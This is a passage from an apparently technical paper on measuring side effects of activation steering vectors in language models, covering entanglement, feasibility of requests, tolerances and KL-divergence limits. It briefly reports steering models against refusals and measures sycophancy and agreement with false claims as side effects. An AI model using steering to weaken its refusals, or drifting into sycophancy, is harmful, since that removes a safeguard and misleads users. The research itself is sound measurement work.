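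Tests of general ability are necessary, but they miss many changes in behaviour. In the experiments by Siu and colleagues, entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% whatever they steered, while scores for social behaviours such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations got worse by up to 76%. Even a small improvement can be a sign that the target concept and the tested ability are entangled. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions raised MMLU scores, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

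The comparison with prompting should use a good prompt, the same model and the same measures of side effects. A vector doesn't have to outperform prompting on every measure. It could allow finer adjustment than words like "slightly", or keep working when the conversation pushes the model towards another behaviour, but each of these claims needs its own test. Prompts can also express amounts numerically. Labroo and colleagues got rank correlations above 0.9 for most single qualities from Gemma and Qwen by asking for a level from 0 to 4.

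### When some side effects are unavoidable

One might object that no method can pass these tests when the concepts overlap. If warm answers are necessarily somewhat more complimentary than cold ones, no text can be warmer without also containing more praise, so failing to produce one shouldn't count against a vector.

This is a good reason not to demand zero side effects, but the tests are still useful if the requests are feasible. Chang and colleagues apply a simple version of this rule. A text that already scores 0.8 for formality may get a request to rise by 0.1 or 0.2, but not by 0.5, because the scale ends at 1. They don't check whether the requested scores can all occur in the same text, which is the harder question when concepts overlap.

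Suppose that raising warmth by 0.4 can't be done without raising praise by at least 0.1. A user asks to move from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.3), with warmth first and praise second. The closest that anyone can get while making the full change in warmth is (0.7, 0.4), which has a side-effect share of

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.24.$$

A vector with a share of 0.24 would then be as selective as the concepts allow at that level of warmth. The vector in the earlier example, with a share of 0.555, could still be much more selective.

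The minimum achievable error is hard to determine. One good text by a human writer that meets the request proves that the request is feasible. Best-of-N sampling gives another estimate, because the best of many attempts shows that an error at least that small is possible, though it can't rule out a smaller one. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the best of 128 attempts had an average error of 0.210, and the trained model then reached 0.119 in a single attempt.

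Labroo and colleagues argue that their test requires only that users can tell two qualities apart and ask for them separately, not that the model represents them separately. If a person can write a clear but impolite answer, a model that can't has failed, regardless of its activations. The angle between the steering vectors for the two qualities may help to explain why.

For the side effects that remain, researchers can state in advance how much they will accept. Siu and colleagues set one such tolerance. They discarded any combination of layer and coefficient that changed the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions by more than 0.1 on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

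$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with and without steering. Without this limit, steering against refusals or hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried applying the vector only to prompts whose activations resembled those of the target examples. For refusals, this kept the stronger effect with entanglement close to the level under the limit. For bias it worked badly, because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary instructions and the method often steered when it shouldn't have.

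The limit reduces side effects but doesn't cap the ones that users care about. Even with it, entanglement for social behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B exceeded 10%. The next token can change little on average on harmless instructions even when the model's responses to someone who wants approval change a lot. A more useful tolerance for a praise vector would allow agreement with false claims to rise by at most two percentage points and each other listed behaviour to move by at most 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 4.

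Tolerances for side effects depend on the use. A tutoring program might allow longer answers but hardly any loss of accuracy, and the reverse might be true for a customer-service system. Whatever the tolerance, the data must be precise enough to show that the side effect stays within it. An estimated change of 0.05 with a margin of error of 0.3 doesn't show that a tolerance of 0.1 is met, even though the estimate isn't significantly different from zero.
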